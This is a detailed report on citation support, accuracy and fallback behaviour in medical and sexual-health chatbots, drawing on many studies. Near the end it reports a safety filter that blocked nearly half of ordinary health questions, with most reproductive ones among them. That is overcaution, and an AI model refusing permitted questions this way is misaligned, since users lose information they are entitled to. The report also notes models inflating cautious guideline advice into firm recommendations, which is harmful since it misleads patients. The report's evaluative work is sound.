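The formula also assumes that HallOumi is equally reliable across the whole set. Only 33 of the hand-checked statements were unsupported, too few to tell whether HallOumi does worse on, say, drug doses than on general advice. Only one coder checked each statement, so any mistakes would carry over into the correction.

Grader errors matter more when the true error rate is low. Suppose a chatbot makes something up in 1% of its answers, and a grader catches every case but also flags 4% of the sound answers. The measured rate will be 1% + (4% × 99%), or almost 5%, about five times the true rate. The 4% rate that remained in the oral-cancer study could be too high for this reason, or too low if its grader missed errors.

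### Why other studies found fewer unsupported claims

An earlier project, SourceCheckup, tested whether the sources language models cite for medical answers support those answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) explains the method. Software generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The tested model answers each question and lists its sources. The software splits the answer into single statements, and GPT-4 checks whether the sources support each one. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of a group of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

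In the published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its statements had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. More than half of the answers were fully supported. That share would be only 17% if every answer had five statements and the failures were independent, so the unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers.

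Answers to the public's own questions may be among the hardest to support. In the 2024 version of the test, which used GPT-4 with search, only 30% of the answers to questions from the Reddit forum were fully supported.

The 30% and the audit's 43.3% measure different things. SourceCheckup passes a statement if any source in the answer backs it, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to that statement. A true statement whose supporting link is attached to a different statement would pass SourceCheckup but fail the audit. This could explain part of the difference, so we can't conclude that Google's Overviews are worse than GPT-4o was.

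Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report a much lower figure in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sent Google 55,393 trending searches on all kinds of topics and split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 single claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims: 4.1% conflicted with the source, and the source did not address the other 7.0%. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap to their harder questions and to the different checking model. But in their own data, support fell only from 52.2% on the simplest questions to 46.3% on the most complex, so difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The choice of checking model, and whether it checks single claims or whole paragraphs, may matter just as much.

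### What the physicians' criteria showed

The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points on HealthBench. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs that physicians expected. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors for 11%. Overviews are shorter than the replies HealthBench was designed for, which probably lowered their scores.

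For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had written down an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid. One was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overviews made at least one such claim for 22.2% of these questions, or in about 458 answers. The rubrics for the other 1,409 Overviews listed no such claim. If none of those Overviews made one, the rate across all the answers would be 13%. The true figure is probably higher, since physicians can't anticipate every error.

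A more general check found far fewer problems. For 861 questions, the rubric required the answer to contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the Overviews passed. But 28% of those that passed made a claim the physicians had specifically warned against. A deployer that asks a grader "Is anything here wrong?" will therefore probably miss errors that the grader would catch with a list of known mistakes.

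The researchers corrected the support rate for HallOumi's mistakes but did not correct the 22.2% figure for GPT-4.1's. They compared GPT-4.1 with physicians only on general criteria that HealthBench reuses across conversations, so its false-alarm rate on the specific harmful claims is unknown. When an answer is checked for several of these claims, one false alarm is enough to count it as harmful.

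The Overviews did best on possible emergencies, where 94.9% referred the user to care with appropriate urgency and about 21 of 413 did not.

### Why support is different from truth

Across 2,973 Overviews, Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation) between the share of supported statements and the combined accuracy and completeness score. They had expected Overviews with better support to be more accurate. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

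The researchers offer several explanations. The pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus. Gemini may write mainly from what it learned in training and make little use of the pages. Or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the AI Overviews with Gemini's answers to the same questions without search.

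The measurements may also hide a relationship. An Overview with citations had only about four checkable statements on average, and HallOumi got roughly one in five wrong, so the support rate for any single Overview is very imprecise, which pushes the correlation towards zero. The clinical score also falls mainly because of missing content, which checking the statements present can't detect. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06, among the shorter questions. The researchers did not test whether supported statements were true more often than unsupported ones, so their result does not rule that out.

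A statement can be supported by its source and still be wrong, because the source itself may be false. For example, a web page that recommends turkey tail mushroom against cancer fully supports an Overview that repeats the advice. A correct source may also not apply to the user, as when a page of adult doses supports an answer about a child. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. HallOumi addresses only the second question.

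*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. Some of the results pages displayed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, which is a passage Google takes directly from a web page. The two were inconsistent with each other on 33% of those pages. The snippet's source supported it because the snippet was copied from that source, but this doesn't establish which answer was right.

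Conversely, an unsupported statement may be true, like the clinic chatbot's sentence about the copper coil. The model may have learned it in training, or found it on one page and linked to another. Oumi, which develops HallOumi, tested Overviews on roughly 4,000 short factual questions, most of them not medical. About 91% of the Overviews it could assess gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. So at least half answered correctly but included some claim that their links did not support. Oumi checked the accuracy only of the answer to the question asked, so some of the additional claims may have been false. Google objected that the questions did not resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

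Oumi found that the Overviews became more accurate when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%.

The share of unsupported statements is therefore a poor estimate of how much a chatbot fabricates. A fully supported statement can't be a fabrication, so the share of statements without full support, including uncited ones, is at best a rough upper limit on the fabrication rate. For the Overviews, that limit is about 60% of factual statements, far too high to be informative when 93.4% of answers passed the general check for factual errors. The share of false statements could be higher still, since supported statements may also be false.

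Citation support is more useful when a deployer has chosen and checked the documents, because a claim that matches a current national guideline is probably true, while one that matches a random web page may not be. Even with checked documents, the deployer needs to test separately whether the answers are correct and complete.

### Limiting the search to professional sources

A chatbot's deployer can restrict its web search to trusted sites. Masanneck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this with three models from Perplexity, an AI search company. They wrote 130 questions from the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines and asked each question four times with the whole web available and four times with only the academy's site and its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which version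 had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The neurologists marked the remaining answers either "inaccurate", meaning incomplete or slightly wrong, or "wrong", which included potentially harmful advice. Restricting the search cut Sonar's share of wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7%. It hardly changed that share in the two stronger models, so nearly all of their improvement came from inaccurate answers becoming correct. Sonar, the weakest model, also depended most on its sources. Its odds of a better grade were half as high when it cited at least one nonprofessional page, while Sonar-Reasoning-Pro showed no significant effect.

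These gains are probably larger than a deployer should expect. The questions came from the same guidelines that the restricted search covered, so the right page nearly always existed, which might not be true for a patient's question. The models also date from March 2025, and the stronger ones already gained less.

Better sources also don't ensure that the model reports them faithfully. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether those sites supported the claims. In the Northwestern audit, page quality correlated only weakly with the physicians' scores (0.10 with one checklist and −0.05 with the other).

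## Sexual-health chatbots held to approved text

A deployer can prevent a language model from misreporting its sources by limiting the chatbot to answers that staff have already written and approved. A looser approach lets the model write the answers but tells it to stay within approved text. Sexual and reproductive health services have tried both.

### How a chatbot picks a stored answer

Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive-health organisation, built its chatbot Roo for 13- to 17-year-olds. Roo looks for keywords in each typed question and replies with a matching answer from a library written by the organisation's staff (Liem, Casline and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot*). If no answer fits, Roo says so and offers links or a live chat with a human educator. It handled about 640,000 sessions in 2023.

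A chatbot of this type generally classifies the question, using keywords or a trained model that predicts the user's *intent* (what the user wants to know), and then scores how well each entry in its library fits the question. If the best score passes a threshold the developers chose, the chatbot sends that entry word for word. Otherwise it sends a *fallback*, a stored message such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand", often with a phone number or link.

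SnehAI, a chatbot for young people in India, answers in a mixture of Hindi and English. Population Foundation of India's *SnehAI Aapki Dost* reports a reach of 300,000 users. *An Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Young People's Sexual and Reproductive Health* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chatbot's 2020 version handles typed questions. The software first looks for fixed patterns of text and sends the matching reply if it finds one. If not, a Microsoft language service predicts the user's intent, using keyword lists that include slang and common misspellings.

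Charley, a US chatbot that gives information about abortion, doesn't take typed questions. According to Fox News' *Abortion chatbot Charley helps women end pregnancies*, users work through pre-written prompts, including ones about the type of abortion they want and the date of their last period. The software therefore can't misinterpret a typed question, but users can't ask about anything the prompts leave out.

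Ask-A-Question, the software behind South Africa's maternal-health service MomConnect, finds the five entries closest to the user's question and lets the user pick. In *Why "Ask A Question"?* (2024), Ravinutala, whose organisation built it, promises "zero hallucinations" because no model rewrites the entries. This is true in the narrow sense that a chatbot that only copies approved text can't make up a dose or a journal, but it can still leave a user with a false belief.

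### The right text for the wrong question

Suppose the clinic from the earlier example replaces its language model with a library of approved answers. The entries and scores below are made up. A user writes, "I threw up an hour after taking the morning-after pill. Is that normal?"

| Stored entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Side effects of the emergency pill | 0.78 |
| What to do if you vomit after the emergency pill | 0.72 |
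| How soon to take the emergency pill | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the chatbot sends the first entry: "The emergency pill can make you feel sick. This usually passes within a day or two." The text is true, and the clinic approved it. But she would have learned from the second entry that she may need another dose, which the WHO advises after vomiting within two hours of taking the pill. She may now decide that nothing is wrong and lose the protection she took the pill for. A verifier that compared the reply with the library would miss the mistake, because the reply matches an approved entry exactly.

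A threshold of 0.80 would have triggered the fallback and sent her to the clinic's phone line, which is much safer. But it would also turn away every user whose question the software matched correctly with a score between 0.70 and 0.80. Sending several entries, as Ask-A-Question does, would have shown her the right one, but she would still have had to recognise it.

Researchers found this kind of error in the logs of Paola, an assistant for diet and exercise. *A Process Evaluation Examining the Performance, Adherence, and Acceptability* (2020) reports that Paola sometimes recognised the food in a question, such as fish, but misjudged what the user wanted to know, so its reply was about fish but didn't answer the question. Paola replied appropriately to only 4 of 20 diet questions that users asked outside its script. The sample is tiny and the system is old, but the same error can occur wherever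 software has to guess what a user wants.

### How often matching fails

Wang and colleagues report that SnehAI handled nearly 100,000 typed questions on its health themes in five months. They don't report how many replies fitted the question, though they note that a misread intent sends the reply "off-track". Liem and colleagues don't report how often Roo's replies matched the question either.

The most useful counts come from a neighbouring field. Rosa, a Norwegian chatbot about hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, sends only answers that genetic counsellors and geneticists have prepared. Siglen, Høberg Vetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot*, recorded 1,140 questions over six months. Rosa sent a fallback message to 152 of them (13.3%) and a mismatched answer to 74. The mismatches were 6.5% of all questions,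 or 7.5% of the 988 that received an actual answer, which is the rate the paper gives. The other 914 questions, about 80%, received a fitting reply.

Rosa had done better in an earlier test with healthy people at risk of these cancers, when the mismatch rate was 1.8% and the fallback rate 9.7%. The users in the later study had just learned that they had cancer, and many asked about prognosis, treatment and surgery, which were outside Rosa's scope. Those questions should all have led to a fallback. Fallbacks did become more common, but the mismatch rate quadrupled. A selection-only chatbot can still give an answer when its library has no suitable one, much as the language models in RIKER invented missing facts.

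Dina, another Norwegian chatbot, covers diabetes in pregnancy. *Quantitative User Data From a Chatbot Developed for Women With Gestational Diabetes* (Sagstad, Morken and colleagues, 2022) reports that it could answer 2,512 of 2,838 questions, or 88.5%. This total includes clicks on topic buttons, which always lead to an answer, so the rate for typed questions must be lower. The researchers also counted any reply other than a fallback as an answer, whether or not it fitted the question. By that measure Rosa would score 86.7%, with its 74 mismatches counted as answers. Of Dina's 326 fallbacks, 113 were replies to questions about gestational diabetes, the subject it was designed to cover.

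*Evaluating the Usability of an HIV Prevention Artificial Intelligence Chatbot in Malaysia* (2025) reports a higher figure, 92%, but only for questions the developers had built into the chatbot. The chatbot failed to help in 31 conversations, including one in which the user asked about charity-run clinics in a particular district and another in which the user wanted to talk to a human.

MomConnect's figures have improved, although it is hard to tell by how much. In 2022, Verma reported in *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa* that the right entry appeared among the top five about 65% of the time in tests on past messages. The service's operator had required only 50% before putting the software into use. In the remaining cases, a mother would have received five approved texts without the one she needed, though she could then forward her question to a staffed help desk.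 Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* now reports 83% accuracy for the service, which had handled more than 880,000 questions by 2025. It doesn't define accuracy, so the 83% could be how often the right entry came first or how often it appeared anywhere in the top five.

The same page gives 85% for detecting urgent messages. If this is the share of urgent messages the software catches, it misses about one in seven. Missing an urgent message could do more harm than sending an irrelevant entry about breastfeeding, because the software is meant to pass urgent messages straight to the help desk.

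### Old answers and missing answers

Stored text also goes out of date. *Evaluating User Experience With a Chatbot Designed as a Public Health Response* describes a Brazilian COVID-19 chatbot whose users, interviewed at the end of 2020, had noticed old or missing information. The chatbot had no information about vaccines, which were then on their way.

Abortion law in the United States can change almost as fast. Reproductive Freedom for All, an abortion-rights group, says Charley automatically collects the latest information on state restrictions, nearby clinics and abortion pills from several databases. This saves staff from rewriting each answer, but an error in a database would go straight to users. Ask-A-Question lets users report outdated entries, which works only if they know enough to notice them.

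For at least some teenagers, Roo's weakness was missing content. Liem and colleagues asked 15 LGBTQ+ teenagers to try it and discuss it online for a week. One wrote that it had no reply to many "medium-depth" questions, and four others endorsed the comment. The group wanted more on sexual assault, miscarriage, hormone therapy and chest binding. Planned Parenthood added entries on these subjects, including 15 about transgender health, as part of a revision from May 2023 to October 2024.

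Only fifteen teenagers tested Roo, and their job was to find faults, so their findings can't show how often it fails. The version they used also lacked the live chat with educators. They disagreed about how to improve Roo. One suggested a GPT-4 model trained on sexual-health content, while another objected that ChatGPT "does literally just lie sometimes". Teenagers can still ask ChatGPT when Roo doesn't answer them.

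### A language model with a clinic's own material

The Melbourne Sexual Health Centre, Australia's largest public sexual health clinic, compared three chatbots based on GPT-3.5 in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* (Latt, Aung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built two of them, Alice and Azure, and gave both the same instructions and the same material from the clinic's website and Australian guidelines on sexually transmitted infections. They set Azure to answer only from this material. Alice's platform had no such setting, so Alice could also use what GPT-3.5 had learned in training. The third chatbot was ordinary ChatGPT, without this material.

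The questions came from real calls to the clinic's phone line between January and April 2024. Straight after each call, the nurse summarised the question and the advice given. The researchers collected 200 of these summaries and entered every question into each chatbot. They used five questions to test the rating process and analysed the other 195.

Three sexual health physicians rated the answers separately, then met to discuss any on which one of them disagreed with the other two. They saw the chatbots' answers in random order and without names, but the nurse's answer was labeled and always came first, so the comparison between nurses and chatbots was not blind. Answers rated mostly correct counted as correct, while partially correct ones counted as incorrect. An answer counted as safe if the risk of harm to a patient who followed it was rated acceptable or better.

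The nurses were correct on 192 of the 195 questions (98.5%), and the researchers scored the chatbots on those 192 only.

| Chatbot | Correct, all 192 | Correct, 114 general questions | Correct, 78 clinic questions | Safe, all 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 85.2% | 90.1% | 78.2% | 96.4% |
| Azure | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.2% | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | 64.8% | 82.2% | 39.3% | 94.3% |

The clinic's material helped most with questions about the clinic itself, such as its opening hours, which GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have learned in training. ChatGPT had no special material, but it still scored 13 percentage points higher than Azure on general sexual health.

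Azure did badly there partly because its restriction left it unable to answer 24 of the 192 questions. When Latt and colleagues left those out, Azure's correctness rose to 79.2% and its safety fell to 97.6%. These are exactly the changes that would result if the physicians had marked all 24 refusals as incorrect but safe. On the same 168 questions, Alice was correct 83.9% of the time and safe 95.8%. Neither difference from Azure was statistically significant, so the restriction did not clearly improve the answers Azure did give.

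About 21% of the answers that Azure did give were wrong or only partially correct, even though its settings limited it to approved material. The study doesn't show how many of these contained fabrications, and some may instead have left information out or applied a correct passage to the wrong situation. It reports that all three chatbots hallucinated at some point, ChatGPT most noticeably, but gives no counts. The 21% also can't be compared with Rosa's 7.5%, because the physicians in Melbourne judged whether each answer was correct, while Rosa's figure shows only whether the reply matched the question.

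The safety scores correspond to about 4 unsafe answers from Azure, 7 from Alice and 11 from ChatGPT. The published confidence intervals make such differences look more certain than they are. Alice's correctness score of 85.2% matches 491 out of 576 but no whole number out of 192 (163 would give 84.9% and 164 would give 85.4%), so the researchers apparently counted each of the 192 answers three times, once for each physician. Three ratings of the same answer are not independent, and counting each answer once would widen Alice's interval from 82–88% to roughly 80–90%. Alice's lead in overall correctness would still hold, but the differences in safety might not.

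The set included only questions that the nurses had answered correctly, so their score was fixed at 100% and no chatbot could outperform them on any question. Excluding the other three questions had little effect on the chatbots' own scores. Alice would have scored 85.5% if it had answered all three correctly and 83.9% if it had got all three wrong.

How the researchers collected the questions probably matters more. A nurse had already talked to each caller, worked out what they meant and summarized it, typically in about 14 words. People who type their own questions will often be less clear, and the chatbots might do worse with them. On the other hand, a nurse could ask the caller for details that never reached the chatbots. The physicians also judged the nurses by the nurses' own notes, so they would have missed any mistake a nurse made on the phone and left out of the notes.

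### Rephrasing and filtering

Some developers combine stored text with a language model. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe several such designs in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 studies.

Ana, which runs on GPT-3.5, searches a collection of text that experts have checked. If a passage passes a threshold, the model rephrases it to suit the conversation. If none does, Ana can still converse more freely, whereas another chatbot, TeaBot, gives no answer when its confidence is low. Rephrasing makes a stored answer more conversational but brings back the risk of changing its meaning. For example, a model might turn "up to 120 hours" into "within a few days", and a user on the fifth day could think she was too late.

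A generative version of Woebot has checks before and after the model writes. One classifier screens the user's message for inappropriate requests. The software then searches Woebot's library and uses the language model only to fill gaps. A group of classifiers screens the draft for hate, sexual violence and self-harm. The developers found no violations of their rules in tests with up to 42 invented users. In the trial that followed, they recorded four cases of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm.

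Filters like these detect dangerous subjects, not false statements. A self-harm classifier, for example, is not designed to catch the false claim that ulipristal works for only 72 hours. Human reviewers can catch such errors. Clinicians supervised every reply from a chatbot called Therabot and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that this would be feasible for a service with many users.

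Another design uses stored text only for the riskiest subjects. When a chatbot for students detected signs of suicidal thoughts, it bypassed ChatGPT and sent a pre-written message with crisis lines. A sexual-health service could handle questions about emergency contraception the same way, if it could detect them reliably. Instructions alone may not be enough, since HopeBot, which relied on a carefully written prompt, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance. None of the 21 studies used a standard measure of hallucinations, so the review can't show which design produces the fewest.

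Filters can also block too much. The developers of the chatbot Clare R deliberately made its filter flag more messages than necessary, but they had people to review them. Without reviewers, users may lose answers. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 soon after its release with 500 health questions of the kind the public asks. The model's safety filter rerouted 48.6% of them to a fallback before Fable 5 could answer. It rerouted 23 of the 29 reproductive and obstetric questions, or 79% (confidence interval 62% to 90%). This was the first version of a general-purpose filter, which no clinic had adjusted for its own users. A sexual-health service that relied on it would have needed another way to answer most of those questions.

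## A guideline chatbot that must quote its sources word for word

Developers can let a chatbot write its own answers but require it to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation from its documents. This is a compromise between sending only stored answers, which can't be adjusted to the user's question, and letting the chatbot write freely, which can produce claims the documents don't support. Software can check that each quotation appears in the documents, and the reader can compare it with the claim without opening another page.

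Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well fourteen language models quote their sources word for word. The team, at Johns Hopkins University, built a chatbot that answers from four US guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. They designed it for nurses and other clinical staff, but a chatbot for patients could work the same way.

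### From an answer to a certified claim

GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of the guidelines. For each subsection, it wrote one question asking for a fact, one about an invented patient and one about how to discuss the subject with a patient. A separate model then chose which guideline sections to supply for each question, and it included the right one 91.9% of the time. All fourteen models received the same sections, so differences in their results come from how they wrote and quoted.

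The models had to answer in two or three sentences, attach a short quotation to each claim, and say so if the sections didn't contain the answer. Every question came from the guidelines, so the test can't measure how often the models make up an answer when the documents don't have one.

The researchers' software put each answer through four stages:

1. It split the answer into sentences, and a model picked out those that made a checkable clinical claim.
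2. It checked that each claim had a citation. A citation counted only for the claim directly before it.
3. It searched the cited section for the quoted words. This *string match* ignored differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation style, and it allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation.
4. A model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the question, the claim and its genuine quotations, and nothing else. It decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

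The main result is the share of claims that pass every stage, which Zhang and colleagues call the certified claim rate:

certified claim rate = claims fully supported by a genuine quotation ÷ all claims

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 244 (37.1%) passed. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims remaining after each stage for six of the fourteen models.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
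|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a genuine quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The other three, all lightweight models, failed at this earlier stage. Only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source, and it sometimes ended with a recap that had no citations. Much of GPT-4.1-mini's failure came from its tendency to put all its citations at the end of the answer. When the researchers let a citation count for the five preceding claims, the share of its claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%.

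The stronger models lost most of their claims at the last stage. Among claims with a genuine quotation, the quotation fully supported 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences, which contain more for a quotation to support, but if it had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4, its figure would have risen only to about 45%.

Claude Opus 5 made about three claims per answer. If claims failed independently, only about 5% of its answers would have every claim certified, compared with about half of GPT-5.4's. The real shares are probably higher because failures tend to cluster, as they seemed to in SourceCheckup.

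### Why incomplete support does not make a claim false

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation it attached recommends counselling about "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia" but doesn't mention when to start, so the judging model marked the claim as partly supported.

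Twelve weeks is the usual earliest starting point in US practice, so the advice is sound, but a reader can't confirm the date from the quotation. If the model had written "from 30 weeks", which is too late to start, it could have attached the same quotation and received the same verdict. A deployer who sees "partly supported" knows that some detail needs checking, but not whether it is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second search. For claims that went beyond their quotations, a model searched the sections the chatbot had already received for text that supported the whole claim. Software then checked that this text was genuine. With these claims counted as supported, the support rate rose to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4. The models had received most of the missing evidence but had not quoted it.

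The published counts make it possible to sort all the claims by outcome:

| Outcome | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported by its own quotation | 244 | 405 |
| Full support found in the second search | 316 | 92 |
| Overstates its quotation | 54 | 24 |
| Full support not found | 31 | 6 |
| No genuine quotation | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 658 | 536 |

The overstated claims, 8.2% of Claude Opus 5's total and 4.5% of GPT-5.4's, deserve the most attention. Most made a cautious recommendation firmer, for example by changing "may consider" to "should". Others extended advice for one group of patients to everyone, or presented an association as a cause. Even without an invented fact, such a claim could lead someone to take a drug that the guideline only suggests discussing. The second search did not cover the overstated claims, so a different passage may justify some of them.

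The second search may also have counted too many claims as supported. Software confirmed that the additional text existed, but the researchers report no human check that it supported the claims. Two of them did check the original verdicts, labelling 70 claims by hand. They agreed with all 30 that the judging model had called fully supported and would have upgraded four or five of the 30 it had called partly supported. If the same proportion applied to Claude Opus 5, its certified rate would be about 45–47%. A stricter judging model, Grok 4.3, rated only 29.6% of Claude Opus 5's claims with a genuine quotation as fully supported, compared with 37.8% in the main analysis. Results also varied between runs, with averages over three runs of 41.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 78.4% for GPT-5.4.

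Some of this disagreement concerns what a reader can reasonably infer. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a patient who scores 72 on a measure of kidney function needs no change of dose, where the cited source advises against the drug when the score falls below 30. Physicians accepted 82% of borderline inferences like this one, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. A patient with no medical training might need even more explicit support than GPT-5.5 required.

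An answer does appear somewhat more likely to be correct when its quotation supports it. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both. When the models had to add a quotation, 83.3% to 91.2% of the runs produced a genuine one, but a judging model rated only 48.0% to 78.8% of the quotations as supporting the answer. Keeping only the supported answers improved accuracy but left fewer answers. The quotation rule also made the models answer slightly less often. The largest drop was in Gemini 3 Flash, from 98.3% to 92.8%, partly because it produced more invalid output.

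A deployer could likewise program its chatbot to delete every claim that lacks full support. With Claude Opus 5 under the original instructions, this would remove 63% of the claims, though the second search suggests the guidelines backed most of those. Deleting only claims without a genuine quotation would remove 2% but leave nearly all the overstated ones.

### What a string match cannot detect

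A string match guarantees that the quoted words appear in the cited section. It takes little computation, gives the same result every time, and stops a chatbot from attributing an invented sentence to a real guideline. It does not show whether the words are relevant, sufficient, current or in context.

A chatbot can quote an irrelevant passage when two drugs have similar descriptions. Suppose the sexual-health clinic's chatbot again confuses ulipristal's time limit with levonorgestrel's, but now quotes "taken as one tablet up to 72 hours" from the leaflet. Because the quotation leaves out the drug's name, neither the user nor a judging model that sees only the quotation can spot the mistake.

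Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, measured how often a working medical system presented evidence about one drug as evidence about another. It did so for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, and for 13.6% of those involving recently approved drugs. Ordinary checks for hallucinations and false citations miss this error because every claim comes from a real document. A separate check that the evidence was about the right drug caught 98.7% of cases.

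A genuine quotation can also reverse the meaning of its source. If a guideline contained the sentence "Aspirin is recommended for some adults at high risk but not for adults over 70", a model could quote it as "Aspirin is recommended ... for adults over 70". Both fragments are in the source in the right order, so the quotation would pass the Johns Hopkins string match. The judging model would then approve a claim that older adults should take aspirin. The fourteen models rarely used ellipses, but a quotation that stops just before an exception has the same effect without one.

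Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, found losses of context like this in Google's AI Overviews. For a search about whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer, an Overview stated that many patients choose one to avoid the cancer returning. The cited page mentioned this motive, but it also explained that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations. A reader of the Overview might therefore choose major surgery to prevent a recurrence without knowing about this limit.

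The user's wording can cause similar omissions. Wong and colleagues searched for 13 diagnoses whose existence doctors dispute. Google's Overviews always mentioned the controversy when they entered only the name, but did so 56% of the time when they asked for the symptoms. A chatbot could support every symptom on such a list with a genuine quotation and still leave out the controversy.

The word-for-word match also does not check whether the advice is current. The Johns Hopkins corpus includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease that partly overlaps with the 2025 guideline on blood pressure and the 2026 guideline on cholesterol. A chatbot could quote the 2019 text accurately even after newer advice had replaced it.

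*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a stricter design, VerbatimRAG, which returns only passages copied from the source documents. Because the answer contains none of the model's own sentences, the model can't add unsupported claims or inflate recommendations. But the software can still pick the wrong passage, as Rosa did with its stored answers.

### How instructions and citation formats change the result

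Claude Opus 5's certified rate of 37.1% depends partly on one phrase in the instructions. Zhang and colleagues had asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When they asked instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" and changed nothing else, the rate rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. It rose for thirteen of the fourteen models and fell to 8.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The quotations also became about a quarter longer. The claims may have been no more accurate than before, since a model can raise its score just by quoting more of what it has read.

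Better search would probably help less. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) tested four models on 500 biomedical questions and found that the cited abstract supported the sentence citing it in only 27% to 41% of cases. Giving the models documents known to contain the answer improved their answers but hardly improved their citations.

Telling a model to cite a passage's label is a weaker instruction than telling it to quote the passage. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, Pawlik and Deniziak (2026) gave six small open-weight models 500 questions from the US medical licensing exam, along with textbook passages. In one prompt, they told the models to use the passages. In a stricter one, they told them to answer only from the passages and cite the label of each. In a third, they asked for step-by-step clinical reasoning.

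Under the strict prompt, the share of "unsupported" sentences ranged from 75.5% to 100%. Five of the six models had a lower share than with step-by-step reasoning, where the range was 94.9% to 98.3%. Compliance varied widely, with citation rates of 100% for Gemma 2 27B and 13% for Mistral Nemo. Some models also cited passages that did not exist, which a string match on the labels would have caught. Average accuracy was almost the same under the strict prompt (57.7%) as under the simple one (57.4%).

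Pawlik and Deniziak conclude that strict citation is the safest of their prompts, but their measure is a poor guide to fabrication. A program counted a sentence as unsupported if its wording overlapped too little with the passages. It can therefore flag correct paraphrases and sound reasoning, and miss false sentences that reuse the textbook's words. The figures do not mean that three quarters or more of the sentences were false.

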